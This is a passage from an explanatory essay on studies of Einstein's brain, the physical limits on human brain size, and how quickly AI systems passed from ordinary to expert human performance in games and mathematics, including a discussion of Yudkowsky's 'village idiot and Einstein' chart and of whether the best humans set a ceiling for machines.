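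Albert Einstein's brain attracted much more attention. Thomas Harvey, the pathologist on duty when Einstein died in 1955, removed it without the family's permission, photographed it and cut it into 240 blocks. It weighed 1,230 grams. *Different brain structures associated with artistic and scientific creativity* notes that this is less than average for an adult man, though Einstein was 76 and brains shrink with age.

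In 1985 the neuroscientist Marian Diamond reported that one of four areas of Einstein's brain had unusually many glial cells, which support neurons, for each neuron. The psychologist Terence Hines, in a passage that Neuroskeptic (2014), in *The Myth of Einstein's Brain?*, quotes at length, counted seven measures in each of the four areas, or 28 comparisons, only one of which was statistically significant. By the usual standard, a comparison where there is no real difference has a 5% chance of looking significant. If the 28 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

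1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76

Hines's count is a little harsh, because Diamond had a reason to look at the ratio of glial cells to neurons. She had already found that it rose in mice kept in stimulating surroundings. But even if we count only the four tests of that ratio, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%.

Later claims have similar problems. One study found densely packed neurons in Einstein's frontal cortex, but compared him with only five other people. Another reported that his parietal lobes, which help with spatial reasoning, were 15% wider than normal and lacked a fold called the parietal operculum. Falk, Lepore and Noe examined 14 rediscovered photographs of his brain in *The cerebral cortex of Albert Einstein* and found that the fold was there.

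Falk and colleagues compared the photographs of Einstein's brain with descriptions of 85 other brains and listed many unusual features. For example, a groove that most people have in two or more pieces was continuous in both halves of his brain. None of the 48 hemispheres in one reference work had this feature, but two of the 60 in another did, so it isn't unique. They also noticed that the area controlling his left hand was enlarged. Einstein played the violin, and some long-time violinists have the same enlargement, so practice may well have caused it.

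Almost anyone's brain would look special after such a search. If an anatomist checks 100 independent features, each unusual in one person in 20, the average person will have five unusual features, and only about one person in 170 will have none. Hines (2014), in *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain*, concludes that the studies don't support the claim that the structure of Einstein's brain reflects his abilities. He suggests asking experts to pick out slides of it without knowing whose they are. Success would show that his brain was different, but not that the difference helped him with physics. Frederick Lepore, one of Falk's co-authors, conceded in Discover's *Probing Einstein's Brain for Clues to His Genius* that nobody could prove such a link.

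Studies of living people haven't found a clear physical mark of exceptional ability either. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* (Myers, Carey and Szűcs, 2017) reviewed 40 studies of mathematically gifted people and found that most were too small to give reliable results. In one, an exceptional calculator used much the same brain regions as 11 ordinary people. In another, patterns of brain activity differed considerably between two expert calendar calculators.

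### A brain twice the size

A brain with twice the normal volume and twice as many neurons would need more energy. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, point out that the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. For an adult who burns 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 97 watts, the brain's share is about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. Doubling the brain's energy use would take another 400 kilocalories a day, the amount in 100 grams of sugar. This is trivial in a rich country but would have been a serious burden for a hunter-gatherer in a bad season. A newborn's brain accounts for 60% of the baby's metabolism, so doubling its consumption would raise the baby's total energy needs by 60%, compared with 20% for an adult.

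All of that energy ends up as heat, which the blood carries away. About three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through the brain every minute, enough to remove 20 watts of heat while warming by about 0.4°C. A 40-watt brain could stay just as cool with twice the blood flow. A 200-watt brain would need 7.5 litres a minute, but an adult's heart at rest pumps only about five litres a minute for the entire body. Heat and blood supply therefore allow a brain to use somewhat more power, but not ten times as much.

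Signal speed is harder to improve because faster fibres take up more space. In nerve fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, by about 6 metres per second for every micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). A fibre one micrometre thick takes about 25 milliseconds to carry a signal 15 centimetres, roughly the length of the brain. Doubling the thickness halves that time but quadruples the fibre's cross-sectional area. In fibres without a sheath, speed rises only with the square root of thickness, so doubling the speed requires 16 times the cross-sectional area.

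Doubling the brain's volume makes it 26% longer in every direction, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. Signals would take 26% longer to travel between distant regions. Fibres 26% thicker would cancel the delay, but each would take up twice the space, because it would be 1.26 times as long and have 1.26² times the cross-section. If every part of the brain grew in this way, the larger brain would have no room for extra neurons.

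Doubling the number of neurons would also quadruple the number of connections if each neuron stayed connected to the same proportion of the others. Each connection would be 26% longer, so the brain would need five times as much wiring in only twice the space. Large brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to a smaller proportion of the others and processing more information locally. Brains much larger than ours are possible, since elephants and some whales have them, but extra neurons become harder to coordinate as a brain grows.

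Birth also limits brain size. The pelvis has to allow a woman to walk upright, which restricts the size of the birth canal. A newborn's head is about 35 centimetres around, and a brain with twice the volume would need a head of about 44 centimetres. Caesarean sections partly remove this limit. It was never a strict limit on adult brains, because a newborn's brain is only a little over a quarter of its adult size. Children's brains could in principle grow for longer after birth, though a longer childhood would have been much riskier for our ancestors.

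### When more focus makes people worse

Some psychologists think trade-offs explain why people aren't already more intelligent. They argue that more of a useful mental trait helps only up to a point, after which it interferes with the same task or a different one.

Persistence is a good example. Suppose someone is looking for ideas, that each line of thought produces less as time goes on, and that switching to a new one takes ten minutes:

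| Minutes spent on each line of thought | Useful ideas from it | Ideas per minute, including the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 14 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 |

A drug that doubled this person's persistence would help if they normally gave up after five minutes but do harm if they normally stopped after ten. Experiments with stimulants have found a similar pattern. In one, the wakefulness drug modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people with low initial scores on a test of creative association and hindered those with high ones.

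Evidence of trade-offs between abilities is weaker. Supporters cite Solomon Shereshevsky, who remembered long lists but had trouble with faces and abstract ideas. Obsessive habits in some people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) might be another example. But these people are unusual, and most people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which seems to be evidence against trade-offs.

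There may still be trade-offs. Rich people tend to have both bigger houses and more expensive cars, even though anyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car. Similarly, some people may have brains that work better overall, perhaps because those people carry fewer harmful genetic variants, while each brain has limited space and energy to divide among its tasks. If so, removing harmful variants could improve many abilities at once, but strengthening one ability in an already healthy brain might weaken another.

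### If it's an improvement, why hasn't it evolved?

Bostrom and Sandberg turned this concern into a test for proposed enhancements. If a change would be good for people, why haven't they already evolved it? Anyone who can't answer should suspect a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer, which they and van der Merwe updated in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021).

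One answer is that the trade-offs have changed. Slightly longer brain growth in infancy would once have used up scarce food, but many parents can now easily provide the extra food. Our ancestors had to keep watching for predators, while people today need to concentrate on text for hours, so a shift towards focus might be more useful now.

A second answer is that evolution couldn't produce the change, or hasn't had time. Natural selection can't build silicon chips, for example. It can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse. The human appendix easily becomes infected, and people might be better off without one. But a smaller appendix is even more prone to infection, so natural selection may be unable to remove it gradually, while a surgeon can remove it in one operation. Even a helpful variant spreads slowly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a variant with a 0.1% advantage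 would take 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years.

The third answer is that people want something that natural selection doesn't favour. Contraception is the clearest case, because it means people have fewer children but can plan their lives. Exceptional mathematical ability may be another, if it benefits the person and society more than it ever helped anyone have surviving children.

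The test is useful for finding hidden drawbacks, but passing it doesn't show that an enhancement will work. Stimulants that reduce sleep do badly on it because sleep does more than save energy, and scientists don't fully understand its other functions. Greater brain growth passes easily, but its benefits may be small. Bostrom and colleagues assume a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability. With the newer estimate of 0.24, the expected gain from an extra standard deviation of brain volume falls from 6 IQ points to 3.6. Both figures assume that the whole correlation is causal.

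### Stimulating a champion's brain

*Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* (Krause, Dresler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether electrical stimulation could make an already exceptional brain perform better. The subject was G.M., a 46-year-old German who had practised mental calculation since he was three and had won the Mind Sports Olympiad gold medal for it 11 times. He scored above the ceiling on two tests, so the researchers extrapolated an IQ of over 160.

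G.M. received a weak, randomly varying current through his scalp above the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides. The current lasted 20 minutes in real sessions and 30 seconds in sham sessions, and he couldn't tell the two apart. On each trial he saw a number of 100 or 120 digits, the product of 20 six-digit primes, and had to find one of those primes as fast as possible. On harder trials he also had to give its place in the sequence. He had a list of primes to check his answers against.

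The researchers ran eight sessions over two days, but lost one to a software crash and stopped another because G.M. could no longer concentrate. In the remaining six, three with real stimulation and three with sham, stimulation made no significant difference to his speed or accuracy. His accuracy was almost 11% lower with real stimulation, but the researchers also report four wrong answers in the real sessions and five in the sham ones, which is hard to reconcile with such a drop. With so few sessions, the comparison of accuracy could hardly have been conclusive. Even if all three real sessions had shown lower accuracy than all three sham ones, chance alone would separate the two groups completely, in either direction, one time in ten.

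Nobody else could do G.M.'s task, so Krause and colleagues gave an easier one to six postgraduate students in mathematical subjects at Oxford. Each student attempted 40 multiplication problems, such as 34 × 76 or 3,746 × 7, on one day with real stimulation and on another with sham. They got 68.3% right with sham stimulation and 37.5% with real. Five of the six did worse with real stimulation, and the sixth did about the same both times. Their speed didn't change significantly.

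Krause and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps its excitability close to a set level and counteracts attempts to push it further. On this view, a highly tuned brain has little to gain from stimulation and may perform worse with it. They cite a similar experiment in which stimulation made trained pianists' finger movements worse. They also cite two earlier studies, with 25 and 32 university students, in which random stimulation improved arithmetic learning.

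The results are too weak to support much of this. If stimulation has no effect, an exact calculation gives about a 1 in 16 chance of a difference in accuracy as lopsided as the students'. One student scored only at the 68th percentile on a standard mathematics test, so not all of them were exceptional. The earlier studies used different tasks, different frequencies and five days of stimulation, and these differences, rather than the students' ability, might explain the conflicting results. Testing the idea properly would require giving the same stimulation and a suitably difficult task to many people with a wide range of ability.

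Even a convincing result would show a limit of this method rather than of the brain. Random current is a crude way to change a circuit that years of practice have refined, and its failure is weak evidence about what better training, drugs or genes might do.

### Firm limits and old costs

Food and birth no longer set firm limits on brain size for people with plenty to eat and access to surgery. A brain 10% larger (roughly one standard deviation) would need about 40 more kilocalories a day, and a newborn's head would be about a centimetre larger around. Our ancestors might have died from these demands, but today the burden would be small. The expected benefit is also small, at most a few IQ points.

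The speed of nerve fibres, the space they take up and the amount of blood the heart can pump are firm limits for any human body, though not for machines. They make a human brain ten times as large or as fast implausible. But we can't infer from them how intelligent a brain of ordinary size could be. Exceptional and average people have brains of similar size that run on about 20 watts, so most of the difference between them must come from how their brains use the same resources. A person as far beyond everyone else as Stephen Hsu imagines would have to gain nearly all their advantage from better organisation, and nobody knows how much better organised a 20-watt brain could be.

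## How quickly do machines pass from ordinary to expert human level?

Average and exceptional brains are about the same size and have the same parts. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the difference between them is tiny on any scale that also includes animals. He and many of his readers therefore expected that a machine as capable as an ordinary person would reach genius almost at once. Researchers have since worked out how long this took in several tasks, and their answers range from three to 49 years.

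### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further along, and then continues far to the right. In everyday life, people think of the line as running only from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky measured distance by differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps a few genetic "engine tweaks" separate them, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both.

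The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right. Both placements can be correct because the line has no unit. Einstein's brain had an ordinary human design, but his physics was far beyond what most people could produce.

The essay is mainly about how much room there is above Einstein. Scott Alexander spelled out what the chart might mean for the speed of AI in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, which he published in 2017. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. This forecast needs four steps:

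1. Ordinary and exceptional people have brains of almost the same design.
2. Getting from one to the other therefore takes little design work.
3. AI improves through design work, at a fairly steady pace.
4. AI will therefore spend little time between the two levels.

The first step is sound. AI Impacts challenged the conclusion with historical records, and the second step with an argument about broken machines.

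### Half a century of chess

For each of several tasks, AI Impacts estimated when machines first did as well as a beginner and when they first matched or beat the best people. The table gives these estimates, along with a similar estimate for poker from an independent project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

| Task | Ordinary level | Expert level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program rated about 800, in 1957 | A program rated 2,902, in 2006 | 49 |
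| Draughts | A program that beat novices, about 1956 | Six draws with the world champion, in 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | A win over the top-ranked player, in 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Able to beat a new player, in 1998 | A 5–0 win over a strong professional, in 2018 | About 21 |
| Limit poker | Better than average, in 1997 | Unbeatable, in 2015 | 18 |
| Image classification | Better than untrained people, in 2012 | Better than a trained person, in 2015 | 3 |

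Chess has the best record because programs, like people, have Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at 49 years but acknowledges that neither end of that period is firm. The starting rating of 800 comes from a 1999 book that gives no source for it. The final rating of 2,902, reached by the program Rybka, comes from a Swedish association that mostly tests computers against one another, so it is only loosely comparable with Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. If the end point is instead Deep Blue's match victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the crossing took 40 years.

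The time also depends on the starting point. Between 1957 and 2006, the best chess programs gained about 43 points a year on average. At that pace, going from an average club player's 1,600 to Rybka's rating would take about 30 years. By any of these definitions, machines spent decades inside the human range.

A reader of Alexander's essay suggested why exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady rise in the playing strength of chess programs. The programs look ahead through possible sequences of moves, and a typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further takes about 35 times as much computing. If computers double in speed every two years, they take about ten years to become 35 times faster. Programs can skip many bad moves, which greatly reduces the work, but each extra move still multiplies it.

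Go programs crossed the human range slowly overall, but the end came suddenly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates from informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. Ten years later, according to Slate Star Codex, the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. By March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Someone who had watched only professional Go would have seen the sudden jump that Yudkowsky's chart suggests.

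The dates for draughts and StarCraft are less reliable. In 1994 the draughts program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* therefore concludes only that Chinook was close to the best human level. The start date for StarCraft, a real-time war game, comes from private conversations with people who write programs for it. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) adds that the comparison depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can. The start and end dates also refer to different games, since the beginner-level programs played the original StarCraft and the 2018 winner played its sequel.

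### Three years for pictures

Image classification programs went from ordinary to expert human level in only three years, but the human range was probably much narrower. In the standard test, ImageNet, a person or program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses 81%, the median score of five untrained people, as the ordinary level. Its expert level is 94.9%, the higher score of two people who had studied many of the categories. Programs passed the ordinary level in 2012 with 84.7% and the expert level in 2015 with 95.5%.

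The two trained people had practised on a few hundred pictures. Chess masters practise for thousands of hours, and the best of them outrank millions of other players. Nobody knows how well the most talented person could classify pictures after ten years of work, because nobody has a reason to try. If people competed at it as they do at chess, the expert level might be higher, and machines might take longer to get there from the ordinary level.

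*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same trained person's score as average. It counts programs as superhuman only from 2017, when they made about half as many errors. By its definitions, machines took four years to go from beginner to superhuman. It also mentions that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which makes a lead of 0.6 percentage points over one person hard to interpret.

AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples are board games and that other tasks may differ. The examples are still strong evidence against the general forecast that machines will pass quickly from ordinary to expert human level. Chess players' brains are as similar to one another as other people's are, yet machines took four or five decades to progress from the level of the weakest players to that of the strongest.

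### Broken rocket cars

The argument about broken machines explains how the forecast could fail even though people's brains are so similar. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which can't yet keep up with the slowest one. The similarity of the cars in the yard doesn't mean that the home-made one will be racing along as soon as it reaches 2 miles an hour.

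A slow rocket car may need only an afternoon's repair to its fuel tank, because someone has already designed it to be fast. The home-made car has no such design, and improving it might take centuries. Similarly, the most intelligent people may have copies of the shared human design with fewer faults. The genetic studies described earlier are consistent with this, since very able people seem to have mostly the same kinds of variants as everyone else, in a luckier combination.

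Grace adds that the balance between mutation and selection would keep people different from one another no matter how hard it was for an engineer to improve on the human brain. The spread of human ability is therefore poor evidence about how fast AI will improve.

She also applies the same reasoning to an extreme case. A dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet machines that could do as much as a dead brain did not soon match a living one. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was her point, because two brains can look alike and still differ in whatever makes one of them work.

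The same reader asked whether computers might also improve by becoming better copies of a single design. Grace thought this unlikely, because researchers with a good design would hardly be left with only broken versions of it. The reader has turned out to be partly right. Companies have greatly improved language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write more of it, by training similar networks longer and on better material. The first versions fell far short of what the design could do, though they weren't broken.

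Grace's argument refutes the second step of the forecast, the claim that similar brains imply little design work. But it gives no reason to expect machines to move slowly from ordinary to expert level either. If the differences between people tell us almost nothing about how hard it is to improve a machine, the transition could take a week or a century.

### Why is the human range so wide?

Alexander found the records convincing but still wanted to know why machines so often take decades to improve from mediocre to excellent human performance. The mutation argument didn't satisfy him, because a mouse still seems much further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein. He considered three other explanations.

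Perhaps human brains are poorly suited to the tasks in question. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that has been locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. Its owner needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second. Brains that evolved to move through trees might play chess in a similarly roundabout way. Weak players would then be using almost none of their brain's power, while strong players would have found a way to use more of it. But driving uses sight and coordination, which evolution shaped, and in 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

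Alternatively, a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its overall result happens to fall within the human range. A self-driving car reacts faster than any person but may drive badly on ice. Alexander thought this was true but found it odd that the average should fall within the human range so often. One reader had a good answer, which was that people arrange contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, and so not in tasks like filling in spreadsheets.

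His last explanation is that the human range is enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Suppose an AI project gains four points a year and reaches the chimpanzee's level after five years. At that rate, it needs another 7.5 years to match the village idiot and 37.5 more to match Einstein. The village idiot is still far ahead of any other animal, but the project spends most of its time getting from the village idiot to Einstein.

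Alexander made up those numbers, and real measurements don't settle the matter. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size predicted from its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if we subtract (5 versus 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of three versus five). Alexander also notes that 46 men's brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread about as wide as the gap between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee's brain. This is weak evidence that the range of human intelligence is enormous, because brain size explains so little of the difference between people's IQs.

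If the range is that large, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross it. But Alexander worried that such a range would also mean evolution had hugely increased intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen.

### From school problems to Olympiad gold

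AI Impacts collected its examples before language models could do much mathematics, so mathematics is a useful new test. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The best language model tested in the paper solved 6.9% of them.

They also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A doctoral student in computer science who disliked mathematics solved eight, or 40%. A student with no strong feelings about mathematics solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, solved 18, or 90%, and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips. The 40% and 90% scores roughly define "ordinary" and "best".

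Models soon passed the lower mark. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that, if models improved only by getting bigger, they would need about 10³⁵ parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to reach 40%. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva solved about 50% with 540 billion parameters. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues made Minerva by training a general language model further on technical writing (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). According to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), much of the gain came from having the model write out its reasoning, and from generating several answers and choosing among them.

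Models passed 90% by 2025 at the latest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated problems from that year's contests by difficulty. The best public models solved more than 95% of the first 13 problems on the 15-problem AIME, an American contest that supplied many of the hardest problems in the 2021 collection.

The Olympiad sets a higher standard, because entrants have to write complete proofs. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each solved five within the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. That was enough for gold, which about a tenth of the human entrants won, though five teenagers did better with full marks. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI arranged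 the marking of its own model's answers.

That lead was gone a year later. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from a Chinese social media company scored 42 out of 42. Huawei announced the same score for its own system. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). An American investor gave the problems to four other models and said they all got full marks.

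The length of the crossing depends on which achievement counts as "best":

| Ordinary level | Best level | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on school competition problems, June 2022 | 90% on the same problems, by 2025 | About three years or less |
| The same | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Three years |
| The same | Full marks at the Olympiad, July 2026 | Four years |

The lower mark is too high to represent an ordinary adult. Few adults could match a doctoral student in computer science, even one who dislikes mathematics. The student also answered only 20 questions, so the score could easily have been ten points higher or lower. If a typical adult would solve about 7%, models had already reached ordinary level in March 2021. On that assumption, they took a little over four more years to reach Olympiad gold and a little over five to reach full marks, which is still about a tenth of the time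 the crossing took in chess.

### Harder problems, and easier ones

Models moved quickly through the expert end of the range on FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems from advanced undergraduate to research level. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they solved 2% of the problems in late 2024, before OpenAI's o3 model raised the figure to 24%, and 40.7% by the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that they solved 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but he had predicted only 32% by the end of 2026.

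Most people would score zero on FrontierMath, so it can't measure how long machines took to pass from ordinary to expert human level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* does provide an expert baseline. About 40 strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams and spent four and a half hours on 23 of the problems, with internet access. The teams solved 19% on average and 35% collectively, while a small OpenAI model solved 22%.

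Epoch AI adjusted for the easier mix of problems in the full set and estimated the human level at 30% to 50%, though it doubted its adjustment. Models passed the top of that range in 2026, less than two years after they solved 2%.

The same models can be surprisingly weak at other tasks, which fits Alexander's idea of uneven abilities. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported the 2025 gold medals alongside a simpler test, in which ChatGPT multiplied 4,596 by 4,859 and got 22,325,364 instead of 22,331,964. Zerah Colburn could do such problems instantly at age eight. A single date for when machines became "as good as an ordinary person" at mathematics is therefore misleading, because they passed people at different times on different kinds of problem.

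### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a critic wrote on social media that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, and put this down partly to youthful idealism. But he pointed out that crossing it had still taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also thought machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1.

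Some of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had nothing to concede, because the chart was about how much smarter than Einstein a mind could be, not about time. He rejected this defence and said he had been wrong about how long machines would take to get from one apparent level to the other.

His 7% is a fair answer to anyone who expected the crossing to take decades, but a weaker defence of his own prediction. In other writing from around 2008, he predicted that AI would at some point far surpass humans within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. Five years is much closer to a slow crossing than to weeks or hours. The percentage also depends on the task, since 49 years of chess would be 65% of the same 75-year history.

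Yudkowsky also mentioned that he had won a bet about whether AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. He was right to expect gold early, but that is weak evidence about the width of the human range, because a machine could reach gold early either by crossing the range quickly or by starting sooner and crossing it slowly.

Other defenders of the chart argue that language models are a special case. These models learn from what people have written, so they quickly reach the level of ordinary writing, but going further takes better material, which is harder to find. On this view, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would still go from ordinary to expert level very fast. That may be true, but progress in mathematics shows little sign of slowing near human level, since scores on FrontierMath more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

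### Years, effort and design

If we measure the passage from ordinary to expert in years, AI Impacts was right about games and Yudkowsky was closer about mathematics. Yudkowsky did better still if we measure it by changes in design. Todd attributes recent progress to more training on text, training by reward, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models carry out longer tasks. None of these needs a new kind of network, so a fairly small change in design took machines from ordinary to expert mathematics.

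Chess shows why machines can take a long time to improve even when their design changes little. The programs of 1957 and 2006 both searched ahead and scored the positions they reached. Their basic design changed much less than their strength did, but each gain in strength needed several times as much computing power, and faster computers took decades to arrive. The forecast based on Yudkowsky's chart went wrong by assuming that a small change in design would take little time.

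Effort gives yet another answer. Suppose the resources going into AI have doubled every two years since 1950. By 2026 they would have doubled 38 times, and a four-year crossing would cover only two of those doublings, or about 5%. But because each doubling is so much larger than everything before it, those four years would account for

1 − 2⁻² = 75%

of all the resources anyone had ever spent on AI. The same crossing is then a small part of AI's history in years and most of it in effort. The 75% doesn't prove that the human range is wide, since any four-year period would have used three-quarters of all the resources spent up to its end.

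The number of doublings is probably more useful than the total for predicting dates. Todd notes that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If going from ordinary to expert level takes two doublings of resources, it takes four years when resources double every two years and 16 years when they double every eight. Rapid growth in companies' spending may be part of why machines crossed the human range in mathematics so quickly.

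## Do the best humans mark a ceiling for machines?

The existence of geniuses shows neither that the best human marks a natural limit for any mind, as some people believe, nor that machines could go much further, as others believe. In chess, programs took four or five decades to get from beginner level to world champion level, and then they kept improving.

### The existence-proof argument

An outstanding person does show that something is physically possible:

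1. Srinivasa Ramanujan found thousands of mathematical results, more than a thousand of them new.
2. He found them with a brain, which is a piece of matter that uses about 20 watts.
3. So a piece of matter that uses about 20 watts can find such results.

This is an existence proof, because it shows that something can be done without showing how to do it. If h is the best human performance on a task, and M is the best that any physical system could achieve, the argument establishes only that

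M ≥ h

The best human therefore sets a lower bound on what is possible, but not an upper bound. M could equal h or be far above it.

The argument shows that a computer could match Ramanujan, or do so on 20 watts, only if we also assume that what matters in a brain is its information processing and that other materials could do the same processing. But the limits on blood flow and nerve fibres that hold back a brain don't apply to a machine. Similarly, birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but their top speed didn't limit how fast aircraft could fly.

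The value of h also depends on who happened to live and take up the task. Garry Kasparov's peak chess rating of 2,851 was the human record until Magnus Carlsen passed it. A record is therefore only a lower bound on what even human brains can achieve.

For some tasks, though, the best people come close to the limit. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the champion who drew six games with the program Chinook, lost only a handful of games in about 40 years, so even a perfect machine could hardly have done much better than draw with him.

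### Chess above 2,882

Chess had much more room above the best human. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a rating above 3,600 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs. Carlsen's record is 2,882. If the two numbers were on the same scale, a gap of 718 points would give him an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016

or about three draws and no wins in 100 games.

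But the two ratings come from different pools of players. The programs on the list play one another rather than Carlsen, and the people who compile it have to choose a starting level, so every rating on it could be too high or too low by human standards.

A more direct comparison comes from a 2009 tournament in Buenos Aires, where the chess program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won nine games against human opponents and drew one, for a performance rating of 2,898. Ten games are too few for a precise rating, since one more draw instead of a win would have lowered it by about 130 points. Still, the phone used only a few watts, less than a brain does, and chess programs have improved greatly since then.

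Chess itself limits how well anyone can play, and the best programs may be approaching that limit. They draw so many games against each other from the normal starting position that organisers often start games from positions that favour one side. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a far more capable program couldn't beat an opponent that never makes a losing mistake.

General-purpose models have also passed the best people in competitive programming. At the 2026 world finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition, an OpenAI model solved all five problems in the algorithm contest, and no human finalist solved more than three. In another contest at the same event, the finalists had to supply the ideas themselves but could use language models to write their code, and they still lost to models working alone.

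### What computers find easy

Computers overtook the fastest human calculators decades ago. Aaryan Shukla takes about 19 seconds to multiply two eight-digit numbers, while an ordinary processor takes around a billionth of a second. The 70,000 digits of pi that Rajveer Meena recited contain about 29 kilobytes of information, roughly a hundredth of the size of a phone photo.

A pocket calculator from the 1970s could multiply faster than Zerah Colburn or Shakuntala Devi, but it couldn't hold a conversation or recognise a face. Fast arithmetic and verbatim memory are therefore very poor measures of general intelligence. They impress us in people because human brains are badly suited to them, so a person needs clever methods and years of practice to do what a computer chip does with purpose-built circuits.

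### The mathematics of 2026

Finding a proof is closer to what people admire in Ramanujan and John von Neumann. Until recently, a sceptic could point out that machines had solved only problems people had already solved.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns when one system of polynomial equations can be reversed by another. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to him, told Fortune (2026) that mathematicians could check the answer but would like "to be able to tell a story" about it.

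The Riemann hypothesis was more famous and much harder. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula predicts 455,055,615 primes below 10 billion, about 3,100 more than the true count of 455,052,511. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which is 100,000 for 10 billion. In its original form, it holds that all the important zeros of a certain function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line.

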